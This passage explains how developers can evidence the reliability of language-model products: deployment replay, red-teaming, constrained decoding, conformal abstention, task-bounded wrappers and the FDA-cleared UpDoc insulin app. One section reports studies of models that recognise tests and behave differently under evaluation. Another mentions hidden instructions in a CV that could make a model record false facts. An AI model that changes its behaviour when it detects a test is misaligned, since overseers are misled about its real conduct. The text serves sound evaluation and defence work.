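Logs of real use also contain cases nobody thought of. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) replayed ChatGPT conversations at OpenAI to forecast how often unreleased models would fail (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). They removed identifying details, kept each conversation up to a randomly chosen user message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. An automated judge counted 20 kinds of failure. After the release, the same judge scored real conversations with the new model. The forecasts for three releases had a correlation of 0.91 with the later rates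 on a logarithmic scale, and most were within a factor of two to five of those rates. Because the same judge measured both rates, this agreement doesn't show that either was correct.

For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. They were closer than that assumption for 8 of the 11 kinds of failure whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The largest error was for a failure in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues forecast this in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. They attribute this error mainly to differences between the replay software and the real product, and estimate that without those differences the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A developer who expected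 errors of that size would need a forecast of 0.4% or less to be comfortable that the real rate was within a 1% threshold.

Logs also go out of date. Williams and colleagues found that the typical failure rate varied more during one model's time in service than between one model and the next, although changes to the product's instructions may explain some of this. A model with new abilities may also attract requests that don't appear in old logs. Outsiders rarely have access to recent logs. When the researchers replayed WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. That is still accurate enough for a regulator or buyer to make a rough check.

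A staged release collects evidence from real use while limiting the harm. Waymo begins driverless rides in a new city with its own employees and admits the public later. If a developer sent 1% of a million daily requests to a new version for a month, a failure rate of 0.01% would cause about 30 failures, compared with 3,000 in a full release. The developer should choose those requests at random, because employees and volunteers may use the product differently from everyone else. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini suggested that some systems could face looser requirements early in their use. The decision would then openly concern how much risk society accepts, and nobody would have to overstate the technical evidence.

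### Hostile users

A random sample estimates how a system performs on average, but a hostile user chooses inputs to make it fail. If one ordinary request in ten million produces dangerous instructions, a test of a million random requests has about a 90% chance of missing it. Someone who discovers that request can send it every day and keep retrying requests that work only occasionally.

Developers therefore also use *red-teaming*, in which testers deliberately search for inputs that cause failures. Eshra and colleagues point out that this reveals how a system can fail but not how often it will. Williams and colleagues compared their replays with prompts that OpenAI had selected because they had caused failures before. For failures whose rates changed substantially, the selected prompts predicted the direction of the change in 7 of 13 cases, while the replays predicted it in 12 of 13. A developer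 who wants to make claims about both ordinary use and attacks has to run two kinds of test.

An unsuccessful search doesn't prove that there is nothing to find. Jones and colleagues note that a search can miss failures by looking in the wrong place, and can also turn up failures too rare to occur in practice. Their own forecasts don't cover attackers who learn from failed attempts. A claim about attacks should therefore state how much effort the attackers made:

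> Ten professional security testers each spent 40 hours trying to make version 2.3 add an invented qualification to a summary. Each worked alone, with an ordinary customer's access and any publicly available software, and none succeeded.

This claim is testable, because another team could repeat the search and succeed, but it is also modest. Even if the ten were a random sample of such professionals, the result would show with 95% confidence only that at most 26% of all such professionals would succeed. One success may do widespread damage if the attacker publishes the method. The claim should also expire sooner than a claim about ordinary use, because attackers keep finding new methods.

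### Models that recognise a test

A sample from the right population can still mislead if the model distinguishes test cases from real ones and responds differently to them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models with publicly available weights and found an internal distinction between tests and ordinary use in all of them. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own work as tests or real use. It classified as tests 98.9% to 100% of the records from six groups of conventional tests and 5.4% of real conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

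When a model recognises a test, this undermines a performance claim only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence that it does is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models showed a gap in compliance of more than 1%, and another in which a model's stated recognition of a test had little effect on its behaviour. But an average can hide effects in opposite directions. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that a model may refuse a harmful request because it recognises a safety test, or comply because it treats the request as hypothetical.

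The kind of test a model thinks it is taking also seems to matter. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its written reasoning described a test of its abilities than when it described a test of its limits. This is a correlation, and differences between the requests may explain part of it. Checking a model's reasoning for mentions of a test is also an unreliable way to tell whether it recognized one. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found almost no such mentions in most of the models it surveyed, and warns that a model may recognize a test and act on that without saying so.

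Suppose a system fails 5% of the time in real use but never fails when it recognises a test, and it recognises 99% of test cases. It would behave normally on only about 3 of 299 cases and would pass the zero-failure test about 86% of the time. If it couldn't recognise tests, it would have almost no chance of passing. Real models may be nothing like this extreme case, but the confidence level cannot rule it out, because it covers only the chance involved in which cases are sampled. If recognition makes a model more compliant instead, the test will overstate the danger.

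One remedy is to make tests look like ordinary use. When Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of them as tests, almost the same share as for real traffic. Replay is harder for software that edits files or sends network requests, since an untested model shouldn't act on live systems. The researchers had a second language model imitate those systems' responses and a third try to tell real sessions from simulated ones. At first, the third model mistook the simulation for the real session only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to guessing, when the simulator had the original session, a matching copy of the code and records of earlier responses.

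Testers can also try to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua et al. (2026) trained a model to add certain labels to its code more often during tests than in ordinary use. They then adjusted the model's internal activity so that it wrote code in tests as it would in ordinary use. Because they trained this habit in deliberately, the technique may work less well on habits that arise during normal training.

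The recruitment assistant's developer has an easier task because real applications are available. The developer can run them through the same software that employers use, with the same instructions to the model, so that nothing in the input distinguishes the test from real use. After release, the developer can score a random sample of the summaries that recruiters received and check whether the failure rate matches the failure rate in the test.

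## Restricting what the system may output

If a developer limits a system to five possible answers, anyone can read all five and check the software that enforces the limit. This check can show that the system will never output a sixth answer for any input, including rare inputs and those from hostile users. By contrast, a test of 299 outputs that finds no failures supports only a claim that the failure rate is below 1% in ordinary cases. Restricting the output therefore lets the developer prove part of a performance claim and use sampling only for the rest.

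### Constrained decoding

The usual way to enforce such a limit is constrained decoding, which blocks forbidden tokens while the model is writing. The developer supplies a list of permitted answers, a grammar (rules that define which texts are well formed) or a schema, which names the fields an output must contain and the type of value each can hold. Schemas usually describe JSON, a common format for passing labelled data between programs. The software then repeats four steps:

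1. It compares the text so far with the rules and marks every token that could come next without breaking them.
2. The model computes its usual probability for each token.
3. The software sets the probability of every unmarked token to zero and divides the others by their total, so that they add up to one again.
4. It draws a token and adds it to the text. The rules allow the end-of-text marker only when the output is complete.

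Suppose the recruitment assistant must report a candidate's notice period as "one month", "six weeks" or "other", and the candidate wrote "six months" in the application. For the first token, the model assigns a probability of 60% to "six", 30% to "The" and 10% to "other". The software blocks "The", because no allowed answer starts with it, and divides the other two probabilities by their sum, 0.7. This raises "six" to 86% and "other" to 14%. After "six", the model assigns 99% to "months" and 1% to "weeks". The software blocks "months", because "six months" is not an allowed answer, so "weeks" rises to 100%. The assistant therefore reports "six weeks" 86% of the time, although the model would have written it 0.6% of the time without the restriction.

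The answer is on the list but false. This happens because the software checks whether a token can lead to a permitted answer, but not how likely that answer is. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) describes methods that instead weight complete outputs by the model's probabilities. In this example, these methods would produce "other" 94% of the time. Exact weighting is impractical for long texts, but with a short list the software can calculate the probability of each answer.

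The guarantee also depends on the tool. In *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) ran four open-source tools on the official JSON Schema test suite, which covers 45 groups of features. One tool, XGrammar, allowed at least one invalid output in 38 of the groups, while another, Guidance, did so in only one. OpenAI's tool accepted only 9% of a separate collection of difficult real-world schemas, but its outputs for those were all valid. Tools may have improved since, but in the experiments in *The Format Tax*, constrained decoding still produced valid outputs only 92.2% of the time, up from 55.7% without it. A developer should therefore check each finished output with a separate program and withhold any that fails, so that the guarantee depends on a small program that a reviewer can inspect.

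### Fixed answers and approved text

Each kind of restriction guarantees something about the text, but testers still have to find out whether the text is right for the case:

| Restriction | What software can guarantee | What testers still have to sample |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | Every field is present and has the right type | Whether the contents are true |
| Fixed answer set | The answer is on the list | Whether it is the right answer for this input |
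| Quotation | The words appear in the source | Whether they are relevant and complete |
| Approved text blocks | A reviewer approved the wording | Whether the block suits the case |

A fixed answer set needs an option such as "other" or "refer to a person", because otherwise the system must give a wrong answer whenever the right one is not in the set. The system may still not choose that option, as the notice-period example shows.

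Restricting a system to approved blocks of text allows longer outputs. An employer could write 40 paragraphs for replies to candidates and have a lawyer read each one. The model would choose a paragraph by number, and ordinary software would insert it into the reply. The model could then not invent a promise about salary, but it might still choose the wrong paragraph and send a candidate a rejection meant for someone else.

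The guarantee weakens if the model can combine blocks. There are 9,880 ways to choose three paragraphs from 40, and two paragraphs that are harmless alone may contradict each other. The lawyer can't realistically read every combination, so the employer should either allow one block per reply or write rules about which blocks may appear together. If the model can fill in blanks, such as a date or a salary, someone has to restrict those values too.

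### Quotations only

When a system may only quote, the permitted answers come from the source. The recruitment assistant's developer could replace the free-text summary with twelve fields, such as current job title, highest qualification, driving licence and notice period. Each field would contain either a quotation from the application or the words "not stated". Before a recruiter sees the result, ordinary software would search the application for each quotation and reject any that doesn't match exactly. Alternatively, the model could output only the start and end positions of a passage, and the software would copy the passage from the application.

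The assistant can no longer display invented quotations. For example, it can display "master's degree" as a quotation only if those words appear in the application. This holds at any temperature and after any change to the model, as long as the matching software stays the same.

The software checks each quotation against the text it extracted from the file, so if it misreads a page, the assistant may quote the mistake and still pass the check. Line breaks and different styles of quotation mark can cause false rejections, so the developer may want to standardise them before matching. If a match fails, the assistant should refer the field to the recruiter rather than replace the quotation with "not stated", which would be an unchecked statement about the application.

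An exact quotation can still mislead. The field for the current job might contain "site manager" from a job that ended in 2009. A cut can also reverse the meaning, since "driving licence" is an exact quotation from "I do not have a driving licence". Requiring whole sentences would prevent that cut, but the quotation could still omit a correction in the next sentence, or repeat a lie the candidate told.

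The assistant can also miss information, which a string match doesn't detect. If it put "not stated" in all twelve fields of every application, it would never fail the match. Omissions can easily be the larger problem, as they were in the consultation notes that Asgari and colleagues checked.

The developer can now divide the claim in two:

> Every quotation appears word for word in the text extracted from the application. In at most 1% of applications, a field contains a quotation that materially misrepresents the candidate, or says "not stated" where the application gives a material fact.

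A reviewer can check the first sentence by inspecting the matching software. Checking the second still requires a sample of at least 299 applications, although recruiters can probably score twelve short answers faster than a paragraph of prose. The restriction also makes the product less flexible. For example, the assistant can no longer point out that a candidate has changed jobs every year, unless the candidate wrote that.

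### Whether restrictions make answers worse

A restriction could prevent one kind of error while causing others. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported that format requirements significantly reduced language models' reasoning ability. On school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76.0% when answering in ordinary text and 74.7% when told to answer in JSON. When the prompt also specified the JSON fields, its score fell to 49.3%. Unreadable outputs can't explain the drop, because only 0.13% of the model's JSON answers to these problems were unreadable.

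One cause was the order of the fields. On a different task, joining the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo's JSON mode put the answer before the reasoning every time, so the model answered before working through the problem. On classification tasks, however, JSON mode often did as well as free text or better, and it clearly helped Gemini 1.5 Flash choose among 49 possible diseases. Tam and colleagues suggest that limiting the possible answers reduced mistakes in selecting one.

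In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt disputed the main finding on behalf of .txt, which makes structured-output software. According to Geng and colleagues' summary, Kurt attributed the decline to poor prompts, missing context and badly designed schemas. Geng and colleagues used Kurt's prompts to test Llama 3.1 8B and found that constrained decoding slightly improved accuracy. With Guidance, the best tool, the model's score on the school mathematics problems rose from 80.1% to 83.8%. The Guidance project hosts this benchmark, so it also had an interest in the result.

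*The Format Tax* separates the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it by blocking tokens. On three reasoning tests, six models with publicly available weights averaged 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt requested a format, and 55.7% when the software also enforced it. Most of the loss came from the request. Three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, showed little or no loss from the request alone.

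Enforcement can still sharply reduce accuracy for particular combinations of model and format. On competition mathematics problems, GPT-5.4 nano did slightly better with enforced JSON than in free text, but its accuracy fell by 59 percentage points with enforced XML, another data format. It often filled the answer field with a placeholder about solving the problem instead of a solution. A developer should therefore measure accuracy in the exact mode that customers will use.

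Letting the model reason before it has to follow the format recovers most of the loss. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick had models answer freely and then rewrite the answer in the required format. This significantly improved accuracy over doing both at once in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two, but it roughly doubled the number of tokens. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that uses fewer tokens, applying the restrictions only after the model has reasoned freely and produced a trigger token. The product must hide the free reasoning from users because the guarantee doesn't cover it.

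The most recent evidence favours constrained decoding. In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) tested open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, keeping the prompt and requested format the same with and without enforcement. Accuracy was the same or higher with enforcement. The gains were most consistent, reaching 17.4%, when the rules also included a known fact about the answer, such as that it has exactly eight letters. Most of this evidence comes from the letter-joining task, and the researchers acknowledge that they tested a narrow range of tasks.

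Nguyen and colleagues also prove that, for the same prompt and reasoning, blocking tokens can't reduce the probability of the right answer if the rules permit that answer. Its new probability is

old probability / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T),

where each Z is the total probability of the permitted tokens at one step and therefore can't exceed 1. In the notice-period example, the right permitted answer, "other", does rise from 10% to 14%. But "six weeks" rises from 0.6% to 86%, so the proof doesn't rule out a large increase in plausible wrong answers. Without the restriction, the model would usually have written "six months", which is true but breaks the format. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns about this outcome in small models, calling it "wrong answer, valid schema". It matters for a performance claim because a program can catch a broken format, but usually needs a person's help to catch a wrong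 answer in the right format.

### Abstention with a statistical guarantee

A system can also avoid errors by declining to answer when it is unsure. Conformal methods use past cases to decide how sure it must be. Suppose the recruitment assistant fills in the twelve fields several times for each application and uses the agreement between runs as its confidence score. It refers low-scoring applications to a recruiter. The developer wants it to give a wrong result for at most 1% of all applications:

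1. Recruiters check the assistant's results for 999 randomly chosen applications.
2. The developer ranks the wrong results by confidence.
3. The developer sets the threshold just above the tenth most confident wrong result, so that at most nine wrong results would get through.

The next application can produce a wrong result above the threshold only if that result is among the ten most confident wrong ones in the full set of 1,000. If each of the 1,000 applications is equally likely to be the new one, the chance of this is at most 10 in 1,000, or 1%.

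This argument assumes that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Random draws from one population are exchangeable, but applications from different years or different employers may not be. Conformal methods therefore don't correct for a sample from the wrong population.

The 1% is also an average over all the samples the developer might have drawn. If wrong results are common enough for the threshold to matter, there is about a 46% chance that the true rate for a particular threshold is above 1%. To claim a 1% limit with 95% confidence, the developer would have to set the threshold so that it let through at most four wrong results out of the 999.

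How many applications the assistant has to refer depends on how well the confidence score identifies wrong results. Suppose 40 of the 999 results are wrong, and the developer can allow nine. If the other 31 are all among the 100 least confident results, the assistant has to refer only about 10% of applications. If the score is useless and the wrong results are spread evenly, it has to refer about 77%. The guarantee would still hold in that case, because it limits wrong results as a share of all applications, but 9 of the roughly 225 results recruiters see would be wrong, the same 4% error rate as before. A claim about abstention should therefore state both the share of cases answered and the error rate among them.

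A related experiment on computer code shows how large the trade-off between reducing errors and answering more tasks can be. In *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering*, Ravuri and Amarasinghe (2025) had two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, write 100 programs for each task. Software ran the programs on the same inputs and grouped those that gave identical outputs. It returned a program from the largest group only if that group's size met a threshold. On one benchmark, the error rate among returned programs fell from about 65% to 2%. A stricter threshold eliminated the observed errors, but the system answered only 15.6% of the tasks.

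This method isn't conformal, and its mathematical guarantee covers agreement between programs, not correctness. With 100 programs, measured agreement will almost never exceed the threshold if true agreement is well below it. But if the model consistently misinterprets a task, most of the programs may share the same wrong behaviour. Ravuri and Amarasinghe found that the remaining errors were of this kind.

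### Keeping free text on its subject

Some products need free text but should stay on one subject. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) presents VALID, a method that limits the probability of off-topic text, whatever the user types. VALID uses a large general model to write answers and a small guide model that is trained only on text about the permitted subject and does not receive the user's prompt.

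The large model proposes an answer, and the software calculates how probable the answer is according to each model. It returns the answer only if

large model's probability ≤ 2^(kN) × guide's probability,

where N is the number of tokens in the answer and k sets how strict the test is. If the answer fails, the large model tries again, up to T times, and then the system declines to answer.

The guarantee follows in two steps. On any one attempt, the system can't return a given text with a probability above the right-hand side, because it would reject the text if the large model's probability were higher. With up to T attempts, the probability is at most T times as large:

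probability of returning the text ≤ T × 2^(kN) × guide's probability.

The prompt doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so a hostile user can't raise this limit. Suppose k is 3, T is 1 and the guide gives each token of a 20-token off-topic answer a probability of 1%. The limit is then (8 × 0.01)^20, or about 10^−22. If the guide gave each token a probability of 20%, as it might for text on the permitted subject, the limit would be above 1 and wouldn't restrict the answer.

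For medical questions, Emde and colleagues combined Llama 3 8B with a guide of 184 million parameters. They used general-knowledge questions and answers as the off-topic texts. With one attempt per question, they could limit the probability of producing each off-topic text in their test set to 1 in 100,000 while wrongly rejecting 15% of medical texts. The system's score on a medical benchmark fell from 73.4% to 66.7%, and to 47.7% with a limit of 1 in 10 billion.

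These limits apply to each text separately. If 10,000 off-topic texts each have a limit of one in a billion, their combined limit is one in 100,000. A service that answers ten requests a second could then produce about 3,000 off-topic answers a year without exceeding any individual limit. There are far more than 10,000 possible off-topic texts, and Emde and colleagues acknowledge that adding up the limits for all of them is impractical. They checked a finite collection instead, so the result for off-topic text in general still depends on a sample.

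The guide also can't detect whether an answer fits the question. "Once a year" is a sensible answer about tax returns, so a tax chatbot might also give it to someone who asks how often to shower. The guide can't reliably distinguish a true medical statement from a similar false one either. The method controls the subject of the output, so the developer needs other evidence that the output is accurate.

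### Proving properties of a language model

Other researchers calculate how likely a model is to break a rule, without changing its outputs. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool that Lumos used to calculate limits on email leaks. For one prompt, the tool builds a tree of possible responses, always extending the most probable unfinished one. When a response is complete, a checking program decides whether it breaks the rule. If the responses checked so far have a total probability of 70% for those that obey the rule and 5% for those that break it, the true probability of obeying it is between 70% and 95%. This range is certain because the calculation involves no sampling.

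Wadhwa and colleagues applied BEAVER to five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and checked for private information, insecure code and toxic language. With the same computing budget, BEAVER proved up to 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a sampling-based method did. They also combined BEAVER's calculations with random samples of prompts that included adversarial instructions. For every model and task, they concluded with 95% confidence that at least 42% of such prompts were risky.

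Proving that a prompt is safe is much harder. To show that a rule holds at least 99% of the time, BEAVER has to find responses that follow the rule and together account for 99% of the probability. Long free text can have so many likely variants that even a billion of them account for almost none of it. The calculation is much easier when outputs are restricted. With five permitted answers, the software can directly calculate the probability of each one for a given prompt and piece of reasoning.

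The proof also depends on the accuracy of the checking program. A program can test exactly for an email address, but nobody has an equally exact test for a misleading summary. If an automated judge does the checking, the calculation gives the probability that the judge will approve the output, whether or not the judge is right. BEAVER assumes a temperature of 1 with no unlikely tokens removed, so its figures may not apply to a product with other settings.

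Proving something about every prompt is harder still. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, note that someone who can only submit inputs and read outputs may have to try every input, which is feasible only for very short texts. They propose converting the model into a weighted automaton, a simpler mathematical machine for which proof methods already exist. Their theory covers a model with a single layer, whereas commercial models have dozens, and the computation needed for the conversion grows exponentially with the length of the text. They have not yet tried the conversion on a real-world model.

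## Limiting the system to one task

A task-bounded wrapper is ordinary software that a developer puts around a model to control which requests reach it and what happens because of its answers. Restricting the model's output doesn't control either. The recruitment assistant that fills in twelve fields could still receive a tax return instead of a job application, and an employer's software might automatically reject a candidate because one field contains "not stated". With a wrapper, the performance claim can cover one narrow task, and the product can make the important decision in code that a reviewer can read and test.

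### The parts of a wrapper

Suppose an employer wants software to invite qualified applicants for delivery jobs to an interview. The job requires a driving licence and two years' experience. A wrapper for this task has five parts:

1. A screen accepts typed English applications for this job. It blocks everything else, such as a recruiter's request to rank the candidates.
2. The model reads each application and fills in two fields, one for the licence and one for the years of experience.
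3. Ordinary code compares the fields with the job's requirements and decides whether to send an invitation.
4. Another piece of code checks the result before it goes out. It might confirm that the letter is the approved one and that the candidate hasn't already received it.
5. If a check fails, a field says "not stated" or the candidate doesn't meet the requirements, the application goes to a recruiter. This is the safe fallback.

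The code that makes the decision is easy to verify. The licence field has three possible values: yes, no and not stated. If the experience field accepts whole numbers from 0 to 50 or "not stated", it has 52. A tester can run the code on all 156 combinations, rather than a sample, and compare each result with the employer's rule.

A candidate can't trigger an invitation directly by hiding the instruction "invite this person" in a CV, because the model doesn't choose whom to invite. But a hidden instruction could make the model record a licence that the candidate doesn't have, and the code would then correctly apply the employer's rule to false information.

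### Runtime assurance and driverless cars

Engineers have used a similar arrangement, called runtime assurance, for decades to control machines with software too complex to verify. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed an influential version, the Simplex architecture. A complex controller runs the machine most of the time, while a simple monitor tracks the machine's state. If the machine gets close to an unsafe state, the monitor switches control to a simpler backup that engineers have verified thoroughly. The safety argument then depends on the monitor and the backup, so the complex controller can be unpredictable. The monitor must switch early enough for the backup to recover.

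Developers of driverless vehicles contributed the idea of an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a vehicle is designed to work. It may specify the roads, speeds, weather and times of day. A safety claim applies only within that domain, so a claim about dry roads in Phoenix doesn't cover snow in Boston. If conditions move outside the domain, the vehicle has to stop safely or hand over to a human driver.

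Both ideas are harder to apply to text, because a screen for a text product often has to interpret language. An aircraft's monitor can read altitude and airspeed from instruments, and a car can find its position on a map. But "Is this candidate worth meeting?" could be a request for a summary or for a recommendation. If the developer uses a second language model to decide, the monitor is no longer simple, and the developer has to measure its errors too. Ordinary software can apply rules about file type or page count exactly.

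### Insulin doses from a conversation

UpDoc, a prescription app for adults with type 2 diabetes, is a rare example of a wrapper with a detailed public record. The FDA cleared it on 23 December 2025 under the number K253281. The company's summary, which the FDA (2025) published with its clearance letter, describes how the app adjusts a patient's insulin:

1. A clinician enters a treatment plan on a website. The plan names the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose target and the rules for changing the dose.
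2. The patient reports glucose readings, meals, insulin taken and symptoms by typing, speaking or chatting. A connected glucose meter can also send readings.
3. Software computes the next dose from these data and the clinician's plan. It can also tell the patient to eat something sweet, contact the clinician or get medical help.
4. Unless the clinician specifies otherwise, one adjustment can't change the dose by more than 20%. The dose can rise every 3 to 10 days, depending on the insulin. It can fall daily, but repeated decreases trigger a review by the clinician.

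The software separates conversation with the patient from the clinical work. According to *The Weekly Inference*, published by the law firm Steptoe, a locked-down, deterministic algorithm sets the dose, so the same inputs always produce the same dose, and the language model handles only the conversation.

The app's safe fallback is to lock. If the patient reports a symptom that the clinician's plan covers, the app may change the dose, or lock and tell the patient to seek medical attention. If the plan doesn't cover the symptom, the app always locks. This design is sensible because nobody has to foresee every symptom, and the app doesn't diagnose unfamiliar ones.

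### Changes agreed in advance

The FDA also approved a change control plan, a list of changes that UpDoc may make without a new review. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* mentions six categories of change but lists five, and the company's summary also lists five. The five categories cover default settings and clinical definitions, new insulin products, further dosing features, the app's appearance and languages, and new ways to enter data.

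Before releasing a change, UpDoc must run and pass automated tests of individual parts, of the parts working together, and of functions that worked before. The dosing logic must remain deterministic, and a change may not alter the core clinical decisions. Data imported from a new source must match manually entered values with "zero tolerance for deviation", and the app may not make any unit conversion errors.

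These requirements are demanding for ordinary code, and a program can check them. For example, British glucose meters usually show millimoles per litre, while American ones show milligrams per decilitre. A converter has to turn a British reading of 10 into 180, and a tester can run it on every reading a meter can display.

A 100% pass rate is much weaker evidence when readings are spoken, because people can say "one hundred and fifteen" in more ways than anyone could test. If the app correctly recorded all of 300 randomly chosen spoken readings, the result would support only a claim that it gets fewer than 1% of such readings wrong. The plan allows UpDoc to add input methods, including voice commands, but the decision summary doesn't make clear how the zero-deviation rule would apply to them.

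Deterministic logic can also be wrong, and code with a mistake will repeat it every time. Determinism makes mistakes easier to find and reproduce, and a passed test stays valid until somebody changes the code. The approved categories allow some changes to the rules around the core, such as the highest dose a clinician can enter and the symptoms that count as signs of low blood sugar.

### What the public file supports

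In the decision summary, the FDA entered "Not applicable" under the headings for non-clinical performance and clinical studies. But under a third heading, it describes usability studies with patients and clinicians, software tests, an analysis of possible hazards, and cybersecurity work. Its reviewers concluded that users could perform all critical tasks safely and that the software documentation was acceptable. The company states in its own summary that it performed no clinical testing.

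The FDA therefore accepted evidence that UpDoc had built and tested its software properly, that people could use it safely, and that it was substantially equivalent to d-Nav, an insulin dose calculator already on sale. The public documents don't give the number of test cases or participants, or any error rates, such as how often the app records a value wrongly during a conversation, misses a symptom or locks without good reason. UpDoc may have measured all of these and given the results to the FDA, which warns that its public summaries leave out most of what a company may submit, but a hospital deciding whether to use the app can't find the figures in those documents.

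The comparison with d-Nav doesn't fill this gap, because d-Nav's patients enter their data on a keypad. Its record therefore can't show how well UpDoc handles speech and chat, which are among the main differences between the two products.

A trial of an earlier voice app provides some evidence about patients' health. In *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management*, Nayak, Vakili and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 32 adults with type 2 diabetes to use the app or receive standard care. The app's users reached their best insulin dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care, and they took their insulin as prescribed more often (83% against 50%). Sharif Vakili later became UpDoc's chief executive, but Digital Health Insights' *With UpDoc clearance, FDA sets path for care augmented by AI* (2026) reports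 that the company was founded three months after the trial ended. The large differences between the groups are encouraging for this way of adjusting insulin, but the trial was small and doesn't provide an error rate for the product that the FDA cleared three years later.

### Whether the FDA has cleared a language model

In June 2026 UpDoc (2026) announced that the FDA had cleared its software, which it described as the first of its kind to let patients interact directly with large language models. Two weeks earlier, the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) had reported that the agency did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device. After the FDA published its discussion paper in August, a spokesperson for its parent department told MedTech Dive that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but not yet a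 generative AI-enabled one. The same article quotes Vakili praising the discussion paper but does not mention that UpDoc's announcement seems to contradict the spokesperson.

Both statements can be true if they describe different things. In 2024 the FDA used "GenAI-enabled device" to mean a device to which generative AI is "integral". UpDoc's regulated function is to give insulin instructions, which ordinary code computes. A patient can also use the app without speaking or chatting, by typing values or connecting a meter. Someone at the agency could reasonably conclude that the language model is an accessory to a dose calculator, and the company can equally well say that its cleared product includes a language model.

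Record-keeping may also have contributed. The FDA compiles its public list of AI devices mainly by looking for AI-related terms in a device's summary or classification. UpDoc's summary describes "voice and chat interfaces", and the FDA classified the product as a drug dose calculator, under a regulation originally for lung-function calculators. According to Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), the public record doesn't identify a foundation model, its version or its settings. Someone relying on that record could easily overlook the language model. When UpDoc made its announcement, Innolitics could not rule out that it referred to a newer clearance, although McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, a law firm's alert, links the announcement to the December letter.

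The FDA clearance covers insulin instructions for adults with type 2 diabetes, under a clinician's plan. The company's announcement describes a broader platform that adjusts medications, facilitates laboratory orders and coordinates with care teams. A buyer can treat the clearance as evidence for the insulin function, but not for the language model in general or for the other jobs in the announcement.

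### Errors in the screen

A wrapper's claim covers only requests within its task, so its value depends partly on how well the screen recognises them. A screen can let through a request that it should block, or block one that it should accept. Suppose the recruitment assistant receives 10,000 requests. One in ten is outside its task, such as a request to rank candidates. The screen lets through 4% of these and wrongly blocks 3% of the valid requests:

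| | Accepted | Blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the task | 8,730 | 270 | 9,000 |
| Outside the task | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The 40 requests that the screen wrongly lets through are 0.4% of all traffic, and the performance claim doesn't cover them. The 270 valid requests that it blocks are 2.7% of traffic. Recruiters don't get the product's help with these, and more than a fifth of the refusals they see are mistakes.

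The uncovered requests can affect the overall failure rate more than their 0.4% share suggests. If the assistant fails on 1% of the valid requests it accepts, it fails about 87 times. If it also fails on all 40 uncovered requests, the total rises to about 127 failures in 8,770 accepted requests, or 1.45%. The product could then truthfully claim a 1% failure rate for its task and still exceed a 1% limit across all the requests it accepts.

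The developer can make the screen stricter. If it let through only 1% of out-of-scope requests but blocked 10% of valid ones, uncovered traffic would fall to 0.1% and lost traffic would rise to 9%. This is the same trade-off as between sensitivity and specificity in a fracture detector, so the developer has to report both rates.

The overall percentages also depend on what users ask. If 30% of requests were out of scope, the original screen would leave 1.2% of traffic uncovered and wrongly reject 2.1%, even though its two error rates hadn't changed. The developer should therefore publish the error rates separately, so that buyers can apply them to their own traffic. These rates don't apply to someone who wants to misuse the assistant, because that person can rephrase an out-of-scope request until it is among the 4% that get through.

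Over-refusal, or blocking too many valid requests, is easy to miss. A tester who reads only the product's answers will never see a request it refused. Users may rephrase a blocked request or give up without complaining. Over-refusal can also mostly affect one group, such as users who write in a second language. To find such a disparity, testers have to draw cases from all incoming requests, before the screen removes any.

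The fallback has drawbacks too. If UpDoc locked because a patient mentioned a relative's headache, the patient might see a doctor unnecessarily and go without a needed dose adjustment in the meantime. After several false alarms, the patient might stop mentioning symptoms. A developer who calls every refusal "safe" has ignored these consequences.

### A correct calculation from a wrong number

A patient's plan might have the app average three morning glucose readings and raise the insulin dose by 10% if the average is above 130. The patient takes 20 units and has readings of 124, 121 and 115. The average is 120, so the dose should stay the same. But when the patient says "one-fifteen", the conversation software records 150. The average becomes 131.7, and the app raises the dose to 22 units.

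The dosing code made no mistake. Its claim is conditional:

> If the recorded readings and symptoms are correct, the dose follows the clinician's plan.

A developer can verify this sentence thoroughly, but it remains true even if the patient receives the wrong dose. Innolitics, which sells advice to device makers, identifies the same weakness in products like UpDoc, saying that if the dosing code is deterministic, the main risk from the language model is that it will extract the wrong facts or send them to the wrong place.

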